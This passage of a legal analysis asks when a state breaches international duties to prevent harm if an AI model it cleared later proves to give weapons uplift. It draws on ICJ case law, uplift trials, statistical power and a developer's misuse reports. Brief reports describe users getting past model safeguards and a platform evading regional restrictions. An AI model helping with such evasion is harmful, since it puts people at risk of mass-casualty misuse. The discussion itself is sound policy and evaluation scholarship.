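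The opinion may also have lowered the threshold for responsibility. In 2007 the Court required the failure to be manifest. The 2025 opinion finds a state responsible where it "fails to take all measures which were within its power" to prevent significant harm, and that passage omits the word "manifestly". The Court did not explain the omission and may only have been paraphrasing itself. If the change was deliberate, B has an easier case than Bosnia had, at least under the environmental duty.

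The Court called the distinction between the two kinds of obligation useful but "not necessarily an impermeable one". It said that neither kind is inherently more onerous, and that the two often exist side by side and pursue the same aim by different means. The Paris Agreement of 2015, for example, contains both kinds. Each party must prepare and submit a national climate plan, which is an obligation of result. It must then pursue measures aimed at carrying out the plan, which is an obligation of conduct, so a party that tries hard enough but misses its target has not breached that obligation.

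A party also cannot satisfy the duty of result by submitting an empty plan, because the Court held that the plan's content counts too. It took the same view of an earlier duty, under the 1992 climate convention, to adopt policies for limiting emissions. Those policies must be capable of achieving the required goal. A judge who applies such a duty has to assess quality, much as the judges did in Mr Colozza's case. Likewise, if a treaty obliged State A to test models before release, A could not comply by running a test that no model could fail.

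### Three ways to write the prohibition

A ban on weapons assistance could impose either kind of duty or combine them. The following clauses are hypothetical, and no state has accepted any of them.

- **(a) The availability ban.** No party shall allow a model that gives serious weapons uplift to be available to the public from its territory, whether or not the party knows that the model does so.
- **(b) The care clause.** Each party shall take all appropriate measures to prevent people from gaining serious weapons uplift from models released on its territory.
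- **(c) The deadline clause.** No party shall permit the release of a model without first assessing it for weapons uplift. Each party shall suspend access to a released model within 30 days of receiving a credible finding that the model gives serious weapons uplift.

Under the availability ban, A is in breach from M's release on 1 April, five months before anybody knew of the uplift. The breach lasts 244 days, until A restricts M on 1 December, or longer if the people who can still use M get serious uplift from it. If M had become dangerous only through an update in July, the breach would have begun then.

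The clearance of 1 March does not itself break the ban. In a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia, the ICJ had to decide when Czechoslovakia's scheme to divert the Danube became wrongful. Construction began in November 1991, but the Court dated the breach from the diversion itself in October 1992, because Czechoslovakia could have abandoned the works until then. A could likewise have withdrawn its clearance at any time in March.

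Under the care clause, the answer is less clear. Whether A did anything wrong in the spring depends on how well its institute tested M. Whether its delay in the autumn was wrong is a separate question, which depends on what A could reasonably have done and how quickly. Competent courts could disagree about both periods.

Under the deadline clause, A complied in March if its assessment was genuine. If A received the result on 1 September, the 30 days end on 1 October. A is not in breach before 2 October, even if M was helping people build weapons throughout the summer. It is in breach from 2 October until it acts on 1 December, a period that includes the November attack.

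The result depends on how many days A is allowed. With a limit of 90 days, A's time would run out on 30 November. A would be one day late, but the attack would have happened before any breach. B could then complain of a technical violation, but not of an injury caused by it.

### Which event must the state prevent?

Article 14(3) creates a difficulty for the care clause in particular. If a breach dates from the event that the state had to prevent, carelessness is not a breach until that event occurs. The event could be the attack, the help that the attacker got from M, or M's mere availability.

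If the outcome to be prevented is the attack, A is in breach from November. If B's police had arrested the attacker in October, A would not have been in breach, however recklessly it had behaved. This reading fits the Corfu Channel duty, which concerns the harmful act itself, but it fits the care clause less well because a person can gain weapons uplift long before using it.

The wording of the care clause suggests that the event to be prevented is the assistance, so B needs to know when the attacker used M. If he got everything he needed in May, and A's testing in March had been careful, then A was blameless when the event happened and its neglect in September cannot have contributed. If he got the help in October, the event coincided with A's delay. The case could therefore depend on dates in the developer's usage logs. Under Article IV of the BWC, the event comes slightly later, because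 states must prevent the development, production or acquisition of a weapon, and an attacker may take months to turn advice into a finished weapon.

If the event is M's availability, it began on 1 April, and B's claim does not require an attack or an attacker. A would still be in breach only if it had been careless, because the clause remains a duty of effort. If A cleared M carelessly, the breach would date from the day of release; if A cleared M carefully but reacted too slowly in the autumn, it would date from when a diligent state would have acted.

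The choice of event also affects how long the breach lasts, because under Article 14(3) the breach continues for as long as the event does. The International Law Commission gives the example of the Trail Smelter, where the breach lasted as long as the fumes did. The availability of a hosted model is similar. The Commission contrasts the smelter with a duty to keep certain information from being published, where the breach may not continue after publication, since publication can defeat the purpose of the duty. Assistance to an attacker is more like publication, because he keeps what he has learned and a restriction in December protects B only from later attackers.

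Holding a state in breach of its duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs is a poor rule for weapons that could kill thousands. The rule has some merit, since a state that was careless but lucky has injured nobody, and without it courts would have to review prevention policies in the abstract. But it makes a government's responsibility depend on what strangers do with a danger the government left within their reach, and it gives a threatened neighbour no breach to complain of until it is too late. The ICJ can soften this where it has jurisdiction. In January 2020 it ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, years before it could decide whether Myanmar had broken the Genocide Convention.

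It is also uncertain how far the requirement applies beyond genocide. In 2007 the International Court of Justice presented Article 14(3) as a general rule. In its climate opinion, the Court noted that governments disagreed about when a breach of climate obligations begins, and it left the question to be decided case by case. It said that a state that fails to exercise due diligence commits a wrongful act, and did not add that harm must follow. But the General Assembly had asked about states that have caused significant harm, so the Court did not need to consider cases where a state failed to take care but no harm followed.

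Treaty negotiators can settle this question themselves, because the ILC Articles are default rules and states may agree on others. It would be enough to add a sentence to the care clause stating that a party breaches the article by failing to take appropriate measures, whether or not the model helps anyone make weapons.

### Which duty would work best?

B's lawyers would choose the availability ban because a breach would be easier to prove. They would have to show that M gave serious uplift and that the public could use M, and the laboratory's result might establish most of that. Under the care clause, they would need A's test protocols, internal warnings and correspondence, and A holds nearly all of these. French law gives an injured passenger the same advantage over an injured patient, who must prove that the doctor was careless.

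The ICJ has slightly lowered the standard of proof in prevention cases. Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof in the ICJ's Genocide Judgment*, approves of the Court's move from the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt to the somewhat less demanding "proof at a high level of certainty" for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide. This change means the judges can be slightly less sure, but it does not give B access to A's files.

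A breach of the ban may be hard to prove, however, because A would dispute how much uplift is serious, for what kind of user, and compared with which other tools. The deadline clause avoids the argument about care, but states would still argue about which findings are credible, and a state that wants more time has reason to call a finding unreliable. Naming in advance the laboratories whose findings trigger the deadline would prevent much of that argument.

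The availability ban gives a government the strongest reason to test well before release, since it answers for every mistake. After release, however, each further test risks showing that the government has been in breach for months, so officials may prefer not to look. The care clause reduces this problem because failing to look can itself be careless, and the standard from the Bosnia case covers what a state should have learned as well as what it knew. The deadline clause requires a test before release but none afterwards, and because the deadline runs only from the arrival of a finding, governments have a reason to discourage outside research. The clause would need a duty to keep testing, or at least a rule that lets other parties' laboratories submit findings.

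The availability ban makes a government guarantee that its evaluators never wrongly pass a dangerous model, and a government that expected to be in breach within a few years would have little reason to join. Suppose that each evaluation had a 5 per cent chance of clearing a model that gives serious uplift, and that the errors were independent. A state that carried out 40 evaluations, roughly the number CAISI had completed by May 2026, would then have an 87 per cent chance of at least one wrongful clearance (1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87). The 5 per cent is only an assumption, and real errors would probably cluster, since evaluators reuse their methods. But even with a 1 per cent error rate, the chance would be about one in three.

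The climate treaties offer some support for this worry. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised states and the European Union, and its parties have agreed on no new targets for the years after 2020. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, which requires states to submit plans and make an effort. This is weak evidence about duties of result in general, because Kyoto exempted developing countries by design and states had many other reasons to prefer Paris.

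The CWC is evidence the other way. It obliged its parties to destroy their chemical weapons by a fixed date, which is a duty of result, and nearly every state has joined it. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of 2012 but did eventually finish, the United States only in 2023. The likely difference is that a government controls its own stockpile and can destroy it with enough money and time, but no amount of either guarantees that a test will find everything a model can do.

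That favours the deadline clause over the availability ban. A government can suspend access to a hosted model once its law provides for it, so it can promise that result without relying on the quality of its science. The care clause should accompany the deadline, because a deadline alone would allow a careless clearance in March and would let A wait until the thirtieth day even if it could have acted on the second.

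## Does a mistaken clearance show that the state was careless?

State A's institute was wrong about Model M on 1 March. Under a duty of result, that error may be enough for a breach. Under a duty of care, B must show that the institute tested M badly, or that A should have continued to oversee the model after its release. Much depends on why the test missed what the laboratory found in September, because a competent tester could have avoided some kinds of error in March, while nobody could have avoided others.

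### Why a model can pass and later fail

Testers may not draw out everything a model can do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 novices, who used either several leading models of 2025 or the internet alone. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which expert scores existed. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them. If an institute judges a model by what volunteers achieve with it, the result depends partly on how well they use it, and a patient attacker may get more out of the same model.

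A test may also measure only part of what matters. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models with the safety filters switched off. Their tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Among those with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

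The two studies used largely the same generation of models. If A's institute had relied on the laboratory trial, it would probably have cleared them, and if it had relied on the computer-based study, it might well have refused. Neither study is wrong, because answering difficult questions and keeping cells alive are different skills, and an attacker needs both.

Official evaluations have similar limits. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint assessment of a Chinese model by the British and American testing institutes. One of its benchmarks measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. A model could score low on that benchmark and still be good at finding flaws or at biology.

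Models also become more useful after release, even if the developer doesn't change them, because people connect them to new tools. The novices in the laboratory trial struggled with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences, which the models often got wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology-specific systems have since reduced such errors considerably. Two new models came out during the eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. If the developer trains M further, the institute's result applies to a version that is no longer sold.

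Finally, safeguards can prove weaker than the institute believed. In the computer-based study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported that newly developed tests had found two models by the American company Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, more open to misuse in some settings where they operate a computer. The models had given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Opus 4.5 was already in public use, so its users could have exploited this weakness before the tests revealed it.

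### What a trial of forty people can miss

Some trials are too small to detect the effect they were designed to measure. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

Suppose that 10 per cent of novices can complete a task unaided and 30 per cent can complete it with M. The institute does not know this. It recruits 40 novices, gives M to half of them and compares the two groups. Following the usual convention, it will call a difference significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. The calculation, which uses the normal curve as an approximation, goes as follows:

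1. If M made no difference, both groups would share a success rate of about 20 per cent. The gap between two groups of 20 would still vary by chance, with a standard error of √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.126.
2. To count as significant, the gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × 0.126 ≈ 0.248. That is about 25 percentage points.
3. The true gap is only 20 points. Results will scatter around it with a standard error of √((0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 20) ≈ 0.122.
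4. The threshold therefore lies (0.248 − 0.200) ÷ 0.122 ≈ 0.39 standard errors above the true gap. The chance that a result exceeds it is about 35 per cent.

With 100 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 11 points and the standard error in step 3 falls to 0.055. The threshold is then 1.63 standard errors below the true gap, so the trial detects the uplift about 95 per cent of the time.

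Statisticians call this chance of detection the *power* of a trial. The smaller trial has so little power that it would miss the uplift even if its results matched the true success rates exactly, because 2 successes out of 20 against 6 out of 20 is not a significant difference. The approximation overstates the trial's power. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, would detect the uplift only about 24 per cent of the time.

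The smaller trial can still be diligent, because large trials are slow and expensive, and a small one can usefully add to other evidence. It would be much harder to defend an institute that read "no significant difference" as "no uplift". Suppose three of the unaided novices succeed and four of those with M do. The 95 per cent confidence interval for M's effect then runs from an 18.5-point decrease in the success rate to a 28.5-point increase, so the result is consistent with the true effect of 20 points. Any competent evaluator can do this calculation in a few minutes. An institute was careless if it cleared M on this trial alone, knowing that the trial would miss a tripling of the success rate about two times in three.

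The institute could also have improved the trial without recruiting more people. The 5 per cent convention limits false alarms, but someone screening for weapons has more reason to worry about a miss. If the institute had tested only for improvement and accepted a one-in-five chance of a false alarm, the trial would have detected the uplift about 78 per cent of the time with the same 40 people. The drawback is that more harmless models would have gone on to a second round of tests.

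A large trial can also miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned theirs to have 90 per cent power, assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had also expected much higher success rates.

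Calling that trial careless would be unfair. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, kept the people who judged the results from knowing who had used a model, and reported that the trial lacked statistical power. They also published figures that, unlike the headline result, suggested that models helped. When they pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the model group got through. A regulator that read only the headline result would have missed all of this, and B could fairly hold that against the regulator.

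### Risks that appear only in use

Even an excellent trial cannot show who will use a model once it is on the market. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which researchers used the company's Claude models for biological work that could support weapons development. Anthropic found these cases by monitoring its own service.

In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. The investigation led to a platform that had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In another case a researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu with Claude. Filters on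 the stronger models confined the researcher to the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mainly clerical help.

The filters blocked little in the other three cases. One user had the model Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins mostly unblocked. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, but these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

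None of this proves that anyone cleared a dangerous model by mistake. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude. It also does not name the institutions, countries or techniques involved, so outsiders cannot check its judgements. But the cases do show a gap that testing would have left open, because much of the testing in 2025 concerned novices and these users were trained scientists with laboratories.

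The evidence was also held by the company rather than the state. A government that tests a model before release cannot see what users later ask it, unless the developer reports this or the law requires access. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), companies in the United States consult federal officials about such risks voluntarily. If A has a similar system, and M's developer noticed worrying use in June but told nobody, A will argue that it did not know. B will answer that A chose a system that did not require the developer to report what it saw.

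### What A should have known in March

Courts judge a state's care by what it knew, or should have known, when it acted, as in the Bosnia case. In its commentary on preventing transboundary harm, the International Law Commission wrote that due diligence includes reasonable efforts by a state to learn the relevant facts.

A judge who hears B's case will already know that M was dangerous, which makes it harder to assess A's testing fairly. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned how an event turned out overestimated how likely it had looked beforehand. A judge can guard against this by comparing A's test file with what other competent institutes were doing that month, before considering the September result.

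The leading case on assessment before approval is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. It did so in 2005, over Argentina's strenuous objections, and the mill began running in November 2007 (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*).

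The International Court of Justice held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. A state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence. In 2015 the Court applied the rule to Costa Rica, which had built a road beside the San Juan River without first assessing it. The Court found Costa Rica in breach even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. If the same rule covered AI models, a state that cleared one without any real test could be in breach before any attack took place.

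A did test M, so B has to attack the quality of the test, and *Pulp Mills* helps A on this point. The International Court of Justice held that general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain. Each state decides that for itself, taking into account the project's size, its likely effects and the need for due diligence. The Court rejected Argentina's complaints that Uruguay's study had neglected alternative sites and that Uruguay had not properly consulted local people. It found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina and the river commission, but not its duty to protect the river. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the judgment as finding "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence.

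The judgment favours B on what happens after approval. Once a project is running, the state must ensure that its effects are monitored continuously, where necessary throughout the project's life. A's duty would therefore have continued after the clearance on 1 March. The analogy is imperfect, because an inspector can sample the water below a mill, whereas M's effects show up only in private conversations and in what people do afterwards. That may make monitoring harder, but it also makes a single test before release less informative.

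The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) has said more than any other tribunal about how the standard changes. Its *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) concerns states that sponsor private companies to mine the deep seabed. The parallel with M is fairly close, because there too a government approves a private company's risky activity and the company may then cause the harm. The Chamber treated the state's duty to make the company comply as a duty of conduct. It called due diligence "a variable concept", because measures that were once diligent enough may no longer be enough given new scientific or technological knowledge.

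This makes dates important. Suppose A cleared the model on 1 March 2026. Hong and colleagues had published their trial only eleven days earlier, on 18 February, so a court could hardly blame A's institute for not having redesigned its tests around it. A year later, the same excuse would be weak. But the arithmetic of small samples has been in textbooks for decades, so an institute that ignored it in either year would have little excuse.

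### How much care the risk demanded

*Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) lists factors that raise or lower the due diligence standard, including the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and the likelihood and severity of the harm.

The severity of the possible harm favours B, since riskier activities require more care, as in the climate opinion. The Seabed Disputes Chamber gave the example that looking for minerals requires less diligence than mining them. By the same reasoning, a model that can run laboratory software should be tested more rigorously than one that only translates text. But severity cannot decide the case alone, because then even the faintest suspicion about biology would require unlimited testing of every model.

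The Chamber held that the general responsibilities of sponsoring states apply equally to rich and poor ones, because companies would otherwise set up in whichever country checked least. Poisel, in *Deep Seabed Mining*, reads the opinion as setting the highest standards of diligence for all states that sponsor mining. However, the Chamber accepted that the duty of precaution may be stricter for developed states, and that what counts is the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the state concerned.

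A small institute could not run an eight-week laboratory trial, and the law probably would not expect it to. It could still rely on another country's results, clear M for a limited group of users, or decline to clear it. Lack of means is a good excuse for a state that fails to find a hidden weapons laboratory, but a weaker one when the state's own institute declares a product safe without being able to check.

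A will often have relied on the developer's data. This is normal, and the seabed rules also leave the impact assessment to the mining company. But the sponsoring state must make sure that the company does it, and in *Pulp Mills* the Court held that diligence includes monitoring private operators. For M, reasonable checking might mean asking for the raw results, repeating a sample of the tests, and examining a version without safeguards, as CAISI often does. A developer's data can be useful even though the developer has an interest in a favourable result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but outsiders had good reason to trust the findings because the trial was registered in advance and assessed blind. If M's developer concealed a bad result and A had no sign of it, A was probably not careless, and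 it may also want to plead good faith.

The Chamber also treated precaution as part of due diligence. A state must act where the scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". If the duty of care already includes precaution, B need not prove that precaution has become a general rule of customary law.

It is harder to say what counts as a plausible indication. A trial in which six people succeeded with M and two without it surely gives one, even though the difference is not statistically significant. A general worry that AI might help with biology probably does not, because it applies to nearly every capable model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons, though it had not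 shown that the model would. A company's policy is evidence of what is practicable, even though it is not law, and a regulator that demanded proof of danger before asking for the same protections would look lax. The example also shows that precautions can be much milder than refusing a release.

### New facts and new law

A later finding can change what people know about M without changing what the law required in March. Under Article 13 of the ILC Articles, a state can breach an obligation only if it was bound by that obligation at the time of its conduct. The Commission illustrates the rule with a nineteenth-century dispute about British officials who freed slaves from American ships. The umpire held Britain responsible for the earlier incidents, when in his view the slave trade was still lawful, but not for those that happened after it was generally prohibited.

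The laboratory's September result may reveal something that had been true of M since the spring, though it doesn't change the law. That fact could be enough to show that A breached the hypothetical availability ban, but under a duty of care B still has to show that A was careless.

How the laboratory discovered that the model helps people make weapons may matter more than the discovery itself. If it took a week and used methods that other institutes had been using since the previous year, B has strong evidence that A could have found the problem too. But if the laboratory needed a tool that was released in August, the result shows almost nothing about whether A tested carefully in March.

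The two kinds of change are not always easy to separate, because new rules can influence the care that an old duty requires. The Seabed Disputes Chamber used later mining regulations, which required "best environmental practices", to help interpret earlier ones that did not mention them. In the dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over the Danube, the ICJ held that states must give new environmental standards proper weight even when continuing activities begun in the past. B could therefore argue that a testing standard adopted in July raised the care A owed from then on, for as long as A left M on the market, but B could not use that standard to condemn what the institute did in March.

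### Should A have expected to be wrong?

B has a more ambitious argument, which would hold even if the March test had no faults. B may say that A could have predicted that some clearances would be wrong, though not this particular error, because everybody who tests models knows that tools improve, users learn and small trials miss things. Hong and colleagues conclude from their own trial that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models". The International Law Commission also takes the view that diligence requires a state to keep up with technological change. On this argument, a government that tests a model once and makes no plan to reassess it is careless on the day it clears the model.

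A will reply that such a duty has no limit. Any capable model might become dangerous when combined with some future tool, and nobody can test combinations that do not exist yet. If A had cleared 40 models and had to retest each one every month, it would run 480 evaluations a year. Even then it would miss something, and B would say that A should have foreseen that too. A duty of care that a state can never finish performing amounts to a duty of result, which A never accepted. Such a duty might also lead officials to stop clearing models, or to stop testing them and let developers release what they like.

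A's reply is convincing against a duty to discover every danger, but B can ask for much less. In *Pulp Mills* the Court required monitoring throughout a project's life only "where necessary", and a regulator can decide in advance when it will be necessary to review M again. Sensible times would be after a major update, a connection to new laboratory software, a bad result for a similar model, or a run of suspicious requests in the developer's logs. A clearance could also expire after a fixed period unless the institute renewed it. Most models would then need little more than a check of the logs, and monitoring would end when the developer withdrew the model.

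No international court has decided how often a state must review an AI model, and competent regulators could reasonably choose different intervals. But a state would find it hard to defend having neither a schedule nor a trigger for reviewing a model that might help somebody start an epidemic. If A had required regular reports from the developer and tested M again after a large update in June, a court should probably excuse its failure to find the uplift before September. If A did nothing after 1 March, B could argue that A was careless during the summer as well as the autumn.

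## What must the state do once it learns that the model is dangerous?

Suppose that State A's institute tested Model M in March as well as anyone could have expected and cleared it, and that an outside laboratory reports on 1 September that M gives people serious help in making weapons. Leaving M online after that report is further conduct by A, and A has to justify it by what it knows in September. The clearance doesn't settle the matter, even if the developer has built a business on it, because it was a judgement about the evidence available on 1 March.

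### Why a sound clearance stops protecting the state

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), or Prevention Articles, allow for activities that turn out to be riskier than they first seemed. The Commission's examples are a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake and a structure in which new scientific knowledge reveals an inherent weakness. M is more like the second example, since the laboratory found a danger that had probably existed since the model's release.

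The argument against A runs as follows:

1. A state does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could have foreseen. If A tested M carefully, it did nothing wrong on 1 March.
2. The duty of care does not end when the state authorises an activity. It lasts as long as the activity does.
3. How much care A owes depends on what it knows, or should know, at the time.
4. The laboratory's result changes what A knows, and A can still restrict M.
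5. A must therefore decide again whether M should stay available. It cannot simply rely on the March test, because the new result puts that test in doubt.

The first three steps come from the Commission's commentaries, and A can object that the Prevention Articles do not bind it. The General Assembly only took note of the Articles (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). By July 2015 they had not led to a United Nations treaty (International Law Commission, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*).

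They probably don't cover M either, because they are limited to physical consequences. The Commission explains that they cover a stockpile of weapons because of the risk that it explodes by accident, not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war. The danger from M likewise lies in deliberate misuse.

B can still cite the Prevention Articles as a description of how a careful state carries out a duty that binds A on other grounds, such as Article IV of the BWC. ICJ case law also supports the second step. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court required monitoring after approval. It had taken a similar approach in 1997 in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)*, when the Gabčíkovo power plant on the Danube had been running for nearly five years under a 1977 treaty. The Court held that new environmental standards apply to such continuing activities and told the two governments to "look afresh"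 at the plant's effects.

That judgment supports a duty to review M but gives little support for a duty to recall it. The Court did not order the plant to close, and left the two governments to negotiate a solution. It also relied partly on two articles of the 1977 treaty that imposed continuing duties to protect the river. *Norms, Standards, and the Elusive Nomenclature of the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Judgment* (2022) notes that the Court agreed with Hungary that environmental norms had developed, but rejected the legal conclusion Hungary drew from this. B would make the same mistake if it argued that new knowledge automatically cancels an old clearance. A must review the clearance, and its further duties depend on the results.

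### When does A know?

B is unlikely to have a document that proves when A's officials learned of the result. Britain had a similar problem in the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), where it could not prove who had laid the mines that damaged two of its destroyers in October 1946. The Court held that Albania's control over its waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines or shift the burden of proof. But a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another state's territory, so the Court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

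The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait since May and had fired towards foreign ships. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest one was only 500 metres from the shore. The Court's experts had a blacked-out ship sail past an Albanian lookout point on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it. Albania's behaviour after the explosions also counted against it. It protested about British ships in its waters but not about the minefield, and it opened no inquiry.

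B could build a similar case. If A's institute follows outside evaluations of the models it has cleared, or if it asked M's developer about the laboratory's work in September, it would be hard to believe that A did not know of the danger. A's reaction to the attack would also matter, because a government that first heard of the danger in November would normally want to find out why. A could not simply answer that it knew nothing, because the Court held that a state may, up to a point, have to explain how it used its means of inquiry.

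None of this makes A responsible for everything on the internet. If the laboratory posted its result on an obscure website, A's officials might reasonably miss it for some days. Missing it for three months would be hard to justify, because watching for such results is a large part of a testing institute's job.

### Doing nothing

In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), its judgment on the Tehran hostages, the International Court of Justice explained when inaction becomes a breach. It found that Iran knew of its duty to protect the United States embassy, knew from the embassy's calls for help that it had to act urgently, had the means to do so, and completely failed to act. Once militants had taken the building, Iran had a duty to make every effort "at once" to end the occupation.

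The Court showed that Iran had the means by looking at how Iran had acted on other occasions. In February 1979, a government detachment quickly freed the ambassador and his staff after an attack on the same embassy. Three days before the November attack, the police protected the building from a large crowd. And when militants invaded the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah, the authorities soon got them to leave.

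B should therefore find out how A has treated other models. If A once had a developer switch off a faulty feature within a week, A will struggle to explain why dealing with M took 91 days.

The analogy is strongest if A did nothing. Iran had a specific treaty duty to protect the embassy and ignored repeated calls for help, and the Court found that its failure was due to more than negligence. If A spent September checking the laboratory's work, it was slow or mistaken but not indifferent. B would then have to show that a careful government would have acted faster.

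### How sure must the state be?

A cannot restrict a model every time somebody on social media calls it dangerous. Under Article 11 of the Prevention Articles, a state that fears harm can ask the state of origin to reconsider an activity, but it must have "reasonable grounds" and document them. The International Law Commission wanted more than vague fears, partly because the request might lead to the activity being suspended. It described the state of origin's task as taking a "second look", which does not imply that the original assessment was careless. If the state of origin still disagrees, it must give its own documented reasons.

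This is a sensible test for M. A serious finding includes a method, raw results and a comparison with what people can do without the model. A should also ask who paid for the work, because a competitor might welcome M's suspension. If the source does have an interest in the outcome, A should check the finding quickly rather than ignore it.

How sure A must be also depends on the action it is considering. The Commission treats risk as the combined effect of the probability of an accident and the harm it would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the laboratory is right, *H* the expected harm from a week of unrestricted access if it is right, and *C* the weekly cost of a restriction that removes the danger. The restriction is worthwhile if *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently, if *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

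Suppose an attack would cause a trillion dollars of harm and, if the laboratory is right, leaving M unrestricted adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack each week. *H* is then $100 million. If blocking M's help with pathogens removes the danger and costs legitimate users $2 million a week, A should impose the block as soon as it thinks the laboratory has more than a 2 per cent chance of being right.

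These figures are invented, and no court would decide a case by this formula. Nobody knows the weekly chance of an attack to within a factor of ten. But evidence too weak to justify a permanent ban can easily justify a temporary limit, and that conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers.

It also means that A should repeat a sample of the tests at once, and limit M while it does so, rather than wait for full verification. If A had begun a study like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial on 1 September, it would still have been waiting for the results when the attacker struck in November.

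### Recall or restrict?

A full recall is the safest response to M itself, but it takes M away from everyone who uses it for something useful. If M's uplift is in finding software flaws, hospitals and power companies can use the same ability to fix their systems before an attacker gets in. If its uplift is in biology, the users who lose most may be vaccine developers. Article 10 of the Prevention Articles lists an activity's benefits among the factors states should weigh, along with the degree of risk and the means of preventing harm.

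Whether a narrower restriction is enough depends mainly on how well it works. Using the invented figures again, suppose a full recall would cost $60 million a week, $58 million more than the block on pathogens. If the block stops 90 per cent of the danger, the remaining expected harm is at most $10 million a week, so the recall is not worth its extra cost even if the laboratory is certainly right. If the block stops only 30 per cent, up to $70 million a week remains, and the recall is worth its extra cost if A is more than 83 per cent sure of the finding (58 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.83).

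A needs to recall M when it can't block the dangerous ability without also blocking useful ones, when users keep getting past the block, or when nobody can yet tell how well the block works and the possible harm is extreme. Otherwise A could remove the dangerous help, disconnect M from laboratory software, or limit it to institutions that A has checked. Limits on users depend on how well those users are checked. Anthropic, for example, banned an operator that soon returned.

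B can fairly object to this weighing because the benefits go mostly to A's companies and researchers, while B's citizens bear much of the risk. The Commission quotes a 1927 German court decision that compared one state's advantage with the injury to its neighbour. On that approach, A must count B's gains and losses as well as its own. A hypothetical availability ban would leave even less room for weighing, because any limit that still let the public get serious uplift would be insufficient, however useful M was.

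All these measures depend on M still running only on the developer's computers, because the developer cannot recall copies of a model once its parameters are public, even if the state orders it to.

### Whom to warn, and when

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have notified shipping in general about the minefield and warned the British warships approaching it. The Court was willing to assume that the mines were laid only the night before the explosions, which might have made a general notice impossible. But Albanian lookouts reported the ships at about one o'clock, and the first explosion came just before three. The Court held that nearly two hours was enough time to warn the ships.

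A had at least 61 days before the attack. If M's usage logs contained signs that somebody was planning an attack on B, A should have told B immediately. Without such signs, A could still have warned governments in general that M might help people make a certain type of weapon. B could have used even a general warning, for example by asking suppliers to check certain orders more carefully or by preparing its hospitals.

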